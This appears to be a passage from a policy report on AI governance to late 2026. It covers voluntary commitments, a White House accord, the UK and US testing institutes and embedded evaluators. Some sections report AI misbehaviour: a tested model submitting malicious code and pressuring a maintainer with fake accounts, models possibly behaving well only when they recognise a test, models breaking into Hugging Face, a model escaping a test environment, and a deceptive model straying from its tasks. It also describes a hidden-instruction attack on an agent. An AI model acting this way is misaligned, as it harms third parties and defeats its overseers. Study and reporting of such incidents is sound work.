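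A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its model weights, not that the weights were unprotected. Companies have a decent reason to keep their security measures secret, but this secrecy meant that outsiders could not tell a careful company from a careless one. A government could have checked this promise. Protecting computer files from spies is an old problem, and the American government employs many people who are good at it, but it had no right to inspect the companies' security.

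An earlier, less formal check had similar results. Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven companies in July 2024 what they had done in the year since signing. She found better red-teaming and more work on watermarks, but little that would let outsiders hold the companies to account.

Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a framework, according to METR's list. xAI met the Paris deadline only with a draft, promised a final version within three months and took about six. The quality of the frameworks is harder to judge. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored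 52 percent.

Almost none of the frameworks quantified the risk the company would accept or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. The second gap matters more here because the companies' boldest promise in Seoul was to stop. But the criteria are demanding, and a low score partly reflects how young the field is. A nuclear operator can base its risk figures on decades of accident data, which AI companies don't have.

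The best-known dispute over the Seoul promises involved Google. The company made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a detailed safety report only weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promises. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and had described the first release as experimental. The Seoul text does not name anyone to settle such disputes, so this one did not go beyond the press.

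### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House also called it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because Trump prefers the term.

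Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reports that Zuckerberg began thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before. He then drafted the text, according to reports cited by Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, came to the meeting but did not sign.

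The accord fills about a page and calls for four layers of control and audit, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out in order:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
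2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the faults it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Since 2002, American law has required something similar for listed companies' accounts, including internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. Accountants can check a company's books against published standards, but AI auditors have no settled equivalent. The accord leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings with each other.

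The design has strengths. Because it covers training, it reaches models that a company never means to release, which many laws handle badly. The board committee addresses the failure at OpenAI, where executives had dismissed two employees' warnings. Under the accord, the people responsible for monitoring would also report to independent directors, though those directors might still not delay a launch.

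| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7, then 8 more, then Apple | 16, then 4 more | 6 |
| Main promise | Test new models with inside and outside experts | Publish a safety framework, and stop if risks pass its thresholds | Set up controls, audits and a board committee |
| Who receives the results | The public | The public, with exceptions for sensitive material | The company's board |
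| Timing | Immediate | By February 2025 | None at signing; officials and companies set dates in December |

None of the four layers involves a government inspector, and the accord has no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord is much less supportive of future legislation than the 2023 text. Its signatories agreed only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into laws and regulations, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

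### A quick start, or a substitute for law

Supporters of the accord value its speed. If the story of the state dinner is right, the accord went from an idea to six signatures in about a week. California needed two attempts over two years to pass a law on frontier models, and Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. A short text is also easy to revise. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" a House task force's earlier proposals, and a detailed statute might become outdated just as quickly. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in making models safer.

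Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads this as a claim that the job was done. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

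Critics say the companies agreed to little that was new. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the summer's hacking incidents, and expected the consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. He wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions while the public bears the harm.

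Liability deserves more attention than it usually gets in arguments about government expertise, because it requires little of officials, who do not have to decide in advance which tests a model should pass. Someone who is harmed sues, both sides bring experts, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to work out the right precautions itself. A class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach is an early test of this approach. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a California computer-fraud law and argue that the models' acting on their own is no defence.

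But courts act only after the damage is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. The law is also unsettled. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Congress could pass a statute clarifying who is liable for what an AI agent does, and it would not need to hire machine-learning specialists to write one.

### A task force and its deadlines

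On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, would head it. Clayton became chair, with Ferguson and two other officials as vice chairs. None of the four comes from AI research. Ferguson's agency can act against companies that deceive the public, and a broken public promise might count as deception, but Trump had left the agency out when he listed those that would catch wrongdoers.

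The task force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a "failure to take responsibility", but named no penalty.

At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also asked the President's science advisers for a report on the risks, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and other problems. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in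 *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The accord got its deadlines on 3 December, when task force members met the six companies. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies make a weaker commitment on board committees, which they "will aim" to convene by the same date.

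An auditor may therefore start work a month before a company has standards to audit. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The pledges also remain voluntary. The dates still improve on the Seoul promises in one respect, because officials are meeting the signatories within weeks to ask about progress. The first deadline, in early December 2026, had not yet arrived, so it was too soon to judge whether any signatory had kept its pledges.

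### "They're very complex"

Trump justified leaving the inspection to the companies by telling reporters that the models' complexity made it "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." He said he expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to "nab" anyone who misused them. Taken at face value, his explanation meant that outsiders, presumably including his own officials, could not inspect the models.

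The US testing centre is small and has no permanent leader. In 2023 the Biden administration, which was keener on regulation than its successor, also acknowledged that safety testing was "an open area of scientific inquiry". Inspectors would not have had a finished checklist to work from, either then or now.

But the remark seems inconsistent with the accord Trump signed the same day, which relies on outside auditors examining the companies' controls. If outsiders can do that for a fee, complexity doesn't rule out government inspection, though the government would have to hire or pay such people. The accord gave it no part in choosing the auditors. One of the executive orders Trump signed that day told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

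The government also had more experts than the remark suggests. In June 2026 Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their newest models. He put the National Security Agency, which employs many of the country's best specialists in codes and hacking, at the centre of it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. The agency's skills don't cover every danger, but they do cover the one that had just caused the trouble at Hugging Face. The administration chose to make early access optional, though it could have made it compulsory or at least asked Congress to.

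The administration's earlier explanations are more revealing because it gave them before the summer's incidents put it under pressure. In January 2025 Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI. His action plan of July 2025 described a race for "global dominance", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* summarises that period's policy as a belief that leaving companies alone would best ensure an American victory. On the day of the accord he still promised never to "stifle" the technology. He had wanted light rules even when he did not mention complexity, so complexity looks more like a supporting argument than the cause.

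The promises of 2023 support the staffing explanation slightly better than those of 2026 do. The White House in 2023 wanted binding rules and used the authority it had, but relied on the companies to design most of the tests. More experts would have helped it write better rules, but would not have given it the votes it needed in Congress. A lack of expertise was even less of an obstacle in 2026, since much of the accord concerns how a company organises itself. Officials who know nothing about machine learning can check whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, yet the administration left that voluntary too.

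## Who tests the models from outside: public institutes and private evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute examines frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before the public can use them. It had been doing so for almost three years when President Trump said in September 2026 that it would be very hard for outsiders to get into AI models. The British government founded the institute in November 2023, and the American government announced a similar body the same week. The two had much the same purpose and tested models from the same companies, but only Britain went on to spend heavily on testing.

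This makes the pair the closest thing AI has to an experiment on the staffing explanation, which predicts that companies would hand some decisions to Britain once it had experts. The experiment is imperfect because most of the developers are American and a British minister has little power over them.

### One researcher in June 2023

The institute began as a taskforce with £100 million and hardly any experts. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge in June 2023 and wrote in its first progress report that the responsible department had employed just one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived. He recruited from the companies as well as from universities. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and had previously worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung came from OpenAI and is now both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer's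 *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Its budget is around $80 million a year, based on ABC News' comparison with the American centre.

It did this without matching the companies' pay. Its job adverts in 2025 offered at most about £145,000, roughly half of it a special allowance on top of a normal civil service salary. That is close to the 2024 cap of $191,900 on most professional federal salaries in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, also note that the institute attracted top technical people for less than private firms pay. It could offer them unreleased models to study and colleagues who understood those models. So the American pay cap was probably less of an obstacle than it looked.

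### How a test runs

The institute hired staff faster than it gained access to models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers made a non-binding agreement that governments should be able to test models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major developer that had allowed the institute to do any such testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June.

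In a typical test, the developer gives testers private access to a nearly finished model for days or weeks, while the model stays on the developer's computers. Testers often receive a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because they can't measure what a model knows about explosives if it refuses every question about them. They give it sets of questions and practical tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer system, with the tools a real attacker would have. Specialists then look for ways round the safeguards in a version that has them on. The institute's software for running the question sets and tasks, called Inspect, is free, and other countries' institutes also use it.

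Test results mostly compare a new model with older ones. In December 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint report on OpenAI's o1 model. The model solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking exercises, while the best of the older models they tested solved 35 percent. The institutes leave the developer to judge how much risk is acceptable, and therefore whether a model that is somewhat better at hacking is unfit for release.

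Its advice on safeguards is easier to act on. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described giving the British testers prototypes of its protections against biological misuse, along with models that would not refuse requests. The testers sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its systems in response. The American testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with hidden instructions to the agent could, about half the time, take over the computer it was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

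### The test that reached a stranger

In July 2026, one of the institute's tests went wrong. The institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

The UK AI Security Institute then replayed the scenario to find out why, and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, which is evidence against the innocent explanation that it took the target for part of an exercise. When the testers asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful. A developer that relied on questioning the model about right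 and wrong would therefore have missed the problem.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The episode supports public testing because a government body found and published something embarrassing about a leading company's model, and its staff were skilled enough to rule out the obvious excuse. It also counts a little against public testing, because it shows that government experts can make the same mistakes as company experts. The staff had left a dangerous model connected to the internet in the same month that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

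### The American centre

The Biden administration put its testing centre inside NIST, and in August 2024 the centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out the other frontier developers.

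The Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute but took "safety" out of its name. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". (Britain had changed "Safety" to "Security" in its own institute's name that February.) CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump's September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence". Some agencies still do not follow the order, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

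The centre kept testing models after it was renamed. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing before release. By its own count, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that nobody outside the developer had used. It could also work in classified settings and draw on specialists from other agencies. This is a lot of testing for $10 million a year, which makes it harder to attribute the administration's treatment of the centre to a lack of ability.

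In April 2026 the AI researcher Collin Burns became director and lost the job four days later. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). In early November NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still filling in.

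Burns's removal bears directly on the staffing explanation. Britain staffed its institute partly with people who had worked for the leading developers, whereas the White House had such a person in charge of its centre and removed him because of his previous employer.

The centre also largely stopped publishing. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that the White House was restricting it over national security concerns. That month Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked officials to let it publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked why the centre no longer published its findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship, which Trump had told it to study in his own action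 plan.

The halt was not total. Khanna (2026) cites a July assessment on NIST's website, in which the American and British testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to hack. Khanna writes that the following month the model escaped from a testing environment onto the internet.

Outsiders find it hard to judge the American centre's recent work. Transformer observes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the centre found. The British may be better at finding them, as Transformer suggests, or the American findings may be secret.

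In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report in The Information, adds that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre had been asked to report to the White House informally.

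Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, according to ABC News. Others think that being closer to the President could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, leaving the centre with a bigger budget but no freedom to publish. It would then know more about the models, but the public would have no way to check how it used that knowledge.

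### What Executive Order 14409 asks of the centre

The centre does not appear in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 to set up the voluntary scheme for early government access to new models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the main work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. The centre's formal role in the scheme therefore depends on how NIST's director uses this right to be consulted.

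The scheme starts with classified tests of how well a model can hack. A developer can ask whether a model in development passes the threshold, which would make it a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids. Officials help choose these partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration completed the framework by early August.

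The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was bad at hacking but good at designing a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order also came with no new money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and similar centres already have the staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for income. The proposal implies that the government had access to more expertise than it was using.

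The administration chose an intelligence agency that mostly works in secret over a civilian centre that used to publish its results. Secrecy may be sensible for a list of exploitable flaws in American power stations, but it leaves the public with very little information.

### When a request failed and an order worked

Ten days after signing the order, the administration interfered with a model release. Another company had said it could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos model. An administration official told Axios that officials had asked Anthropic to pause the release of its newest models and that Anthropic had not done so (*Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Lutnick then sent Anthropic a letter under export-control rules, requiring it to get a licence before letting anyone outside the United States, or any foreigner inside it, use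 Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by cutting off every customer, including Americans, and it did so that night. It called the matter a misunderstanding. The company already had an agreement to let the Commerce Department's testers examine its models, yet it had ignored a government request and then obeyed an order within hours.

The White House then began to influence who could use new models. In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval of which partners got their strongest hacking models first. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this (Constantin 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

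### Seventeen days

The British institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and giving it that power would take an act of Parliament. For almost three years this mattered little, because the leading developers cooperated.

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to Cairncross's office. An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and added, "Because they're American companies."

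Anthropic seemed to have complied already. It had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to some American organisations while it worked with the government on wider access. Claude Opus 5.5 then became the second model in a month that Anthropic declined to submit for British testing, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

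The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but it must have lasted longer for Mythos 5.1. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried a Reuters summary of the Telegraph story, says that companies were free to share models again but not whether they had done so.

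The reported request had no penalty attached, but Anthropic had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion because it had received an export order from the same administration three months earlier. The institute had more than 100 specialists and a record of useful findings, while Cairncross's office is a policy staff with no AI laboratory. When the two wanted different things, at least one developer complied with Cairncross's office, which had legal power behind it.

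### Assessors inside the companies

Private evaluators do some of the work that the public bodies cannot. They had very little access at first. In early 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 before its release but could not retrain the model and never saw the final version. By 2025 OpenAI was giving METR more information, including access to GPT-5's reasoning, and in return OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published about it.

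In autumn 2026 both companies took on embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as company staff. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees had such access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is best known for testing whether models deceive their developers, while Transluce and Goodfire build tools for studying how models work and behave.

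| Arrangement | Access and scope | What the company can remove | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to an employee's | Narrow redactions | Anthropic cannot veto a report |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | Depends on the agreement | More limited rights than METR's |
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Confidential information | Each publishes independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |

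An evaluator with this kind of access can see things that someone testing a finished model for two weeks cannot. Examples include the staff warnings that OpenAI's executives dismissed before the Hugging Face breach, or a model that the company never plans to release.

The terms have gaps. Much depends on what counts as confidential, and a company facing an unpleasant finding will be tempted to interpret the word broadly. When developers release new models every couple of months, a late report may describe a model that customers have stopped using. At OpenAI, the agreed scope could also prevent an assessor from examining questions that are awkward for the company.

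Evaluators may also have a conflict of interest when the developers they assess pay them or buy other services from them, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out. METR has said that it does not charge AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Goodfire is a business, and one of its early investors was Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. In 2025 a group of evaluators proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should stand aside, but no regulator enforces them. Few evaluators do this work, and METR is already inside both companies. Demand for them will grow as the September accord's audit deadline arrives and Illinois's audit law takes effect.

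Anthropic and OpenAI have still given something up. Anthropic can no longer prevent METR from publishing a damaging conclusion unless it ends the arrangement and explains why. But METR, which the company chose for the job, can only tell the public about a release and cannot stop it.

### What the companies gave up

In Britain, companies let the institute look for weaknesses in their models, which takes rare skills and a lot of time, and they fixed many of those it found. This is useful because criminals can't use a flaw that OpenAI fixes before launch. But the companies still decided for themselves whether to release a model. No developer has announced that it cancelled a release because the institute advised against it. The best-known cancellation, of GPT-6.1 Astra, followed OpenAI's own tests.

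Britain never formally asked the companies to give up control, so it would be unfair to conclude that they refused. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. The Guardian reported the following February that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri were still describing the necessary law as something for the future. By then Britain had employed the experts for three years, but its ministers lacked a reason to upset Washington and the companies, and hiring more machine-learning researchers would not have given them one.

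The clearest case of a government taking a decision away from a company is the American export order of June 2026, in which expertise played little part. Commerce officials acted on another company's claim about Mythos, using a law written for goods that cross borders. They wanted to stop foreigners from using two models, but American customers lost access too. Officials who knew more about how Anthropic serves its customers might have written an order that the company could obey without cutting everyone off.

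## Other reasons companies governed themselves

Britain's experience suggests that a shortage of public expertise was not the only reason AI companies kept control of their releases. People offer several other explanations. Companies may have restrained themselves to prevent new laws, or because visible caution was good for business. Their founders may have believed in restraint and trusted nobody else to exercise it. Or politicians may have been able to take control but chose not to.

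### Heading off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives an economic model of a common suspicion, that companies behave well to avoid regulation. In the model, getting a law passed takes the public time and money, so a firm can voluntarily clean up just enough to make a campaign for the law not worth the trouble.

Suppose some factories do $100 million of harm to a town. A law would end all of it, but campaigning for the law would cost the residents $30 million. If the factories do nothing, the residents campaign and gain $70 million overall. If the factories voluntarily remove slightly more than $70 million of the harm, the law would remove less than $30 million more, so the residents don't campaign. Obeying the law would have cost the factories $60 million, but the voluntary clean-up costs them only $25 million because they start with the cheapest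 measures. The factories save $35 million, and the residents end up slightly better off than if they had campaigned and won.

How much harm the factories need to remove depends on how much it would cost to campaign for a law. If the campaign would cost $60 million, they need to remove only a little over $40 million of the harm. If it would cost more than $100 million, they don't need to remove any. Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on data about toxic chemical releases. They measured the threat of regulation by growth in the membership of conservation groups, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat grew.

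This counts against the explanation that governments lacked expert staff. A government without experts finds it harder to write a good law, so campaigning for one is more expensive or achieves less. In the model, firms that face such a government restrain themselves less. A shortage of public expertise could explain why nobody else governed AI, but not why the companies wrote rules for themselves.

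The model fits AI only from about 2023. Nobody was threatening to regulate DeepMind in 2014, or OpenAI when it held back GPT-2. But the White House commitments and the first safety frameworks came in a year when the government was discussing binding rules. After the Trump administration took office in January 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened parts of their frameworks, and Anthropic cited changed attitudes in Washington as one reason. Competition was increasing at the same time, so the timing alone does not prove much.

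### What the companies did about actual bills

Lobbying is better evidence, because it shows what a company does when a particular law is close to passing. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan, and let the attorney general sue developers that caused serious harm.

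OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter of 21 August but said it supported federal regulation. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that the letter did not criticise any of its provisions, and that he was asking the laboratories to do safety tests they had already promised (*Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). If OpenAI had been governing itself because the state could not, it should not have minded much when the state asked for the same tests. Beyond those tests, the bill would mainly have added the risk of a lawsuit.

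Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters too. According to The Markup (2024), the industry argued that the bill endangered start-ups and open-source models, which anyone can download and change. In their letters, the companies said little about the bill's protections for whistleblowers, which the state could have enforced without machine-learning staff.

Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, The Decoder reported. It had asked legislators to remove the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have overseen the developers, and the legislature did so in August. Anthropic objected that the office would regulate before anyone knew which rules worked. That is a respectable argument, but the developer friendliest to the bill had helped to remove the part that would have given California some experts of its own, and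 the state ended up with less capacity as a result.

By 2026 the companies were supporting some laws. In Illinois, OpenAI backed two quite different bills. SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from liability even if their models caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Fortune (2026). The other bill was SB 315, an audit law that Illinois went on to pass. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode and has often criticised the company.

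Politico describes OpenAI's plan as getting states to pass laws that the industry can accept. That is still a way to head off strict laws, since a mild one makes them seem less urgent. SB 315 is fairly mild in its timing. Its framework and audit duties for large developers begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The theory risks becoming unfalsifiable if opposing a law and supporting one both count in its favour. It best explains OpenAI's positions on SB 1047 and SB 3444, where the company resisted legal consequences for harm and said it had no objection to safety itself, but it doesn't explain well why Anthropic opposed a liability shield that would have protected Anthropic.

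### Customers, staff, insurers and investors

Firms have other reasons to restrain themselves. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied voluntary cuts in pollution, list several: avoiding future liability, deterring boycotts, attracting fewer inspections, and encouraging strict standards that cost rivals more than they cost the firm.

Customers are the most obvious source of pressure. A bank does not want a model that leaks its files or lies about whether it finished a task, so a developer has a commercial reason to test for both. That reason alone could explain why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which was deceptive and strayed outside its tasks. It explains much less about why developers guard against biological weapons, because most victims of an epidemic would have no dealings with the developer, and the bank gets the same service whether or not the model would also help a terrorist.

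Employees have also pushed for safety, and they are expensive to replace. Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported SB 1047, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Those at OpenAI and Meta contradicted their companies, which did not change their positions. Staff pressure has a mixed record. Google's employees got the company out of Project Maven but could not stop its later Pentagon deal, and OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back a dismissed chief executive.

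Insurers have played little part so far. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2020 proposal for regulatory markets, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy organisation Fathom, argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that insurers cannot price the risks of AI until the law is clear about who pays for the harm. A liability shield like SB 3444 would remove much of the need for insurance against the worst cases.

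According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's policy proposals serve its business, because it needs to show investors that it leads in safety and wants to protect its position in a crowded market. That is plausible, although the rules Anthropic proposed in 2026 would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending. They would impose costs on Meta and xAI but not on start-ups below those thresholds.

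The commercial explanation works best for the parts of self-governance that buyers can see, such as the frameworks and the reports published with each model. It works less well for monitoring models before release, because buyers cannot see whether a company does this properly. OpenAI failed to do so before the Hugging Face breach.

### Founders who trusted nobody else

The founders of these companies feared AI before there was money in it, and they feared each other. In the 2015 email proposing what became OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". DeepMind's founders had already tried to protect their work from Google by contract. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build the same technology at a company of their own.

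Some AI developers also distrust governments. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that powerful AI in the wrong hands could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy". He worries about an automated army that would obey unlawful orders, and about surveillance that could work out the private details of every citizen's life. Someone who believes this will hesitate to give the state complete control of AI, however many experts it employs.

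Conviction explains the early years better than anything else, but the companies often gave way when a commitment became expensive, which weakens the explanation. DeepMind's managers accepted Google's control, OpenAI removed its cap on profits, Google deleted its promise about weapons, and Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Distrust of rivals can encourage caution, but it also gives a founder who thinks the other laboratories are reckless a reason to build the technology first, which is more profitable.

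### Legislators who chose not to act

California offers a fairly clean test of whether legislators lacked experts or political will. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The state had not hired a large staff of AI specialists in between, but the new bill was milder and the companies found it easier to accept. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of how people used them. He also mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but he did not complain that the state had nobody to enforce the bill.

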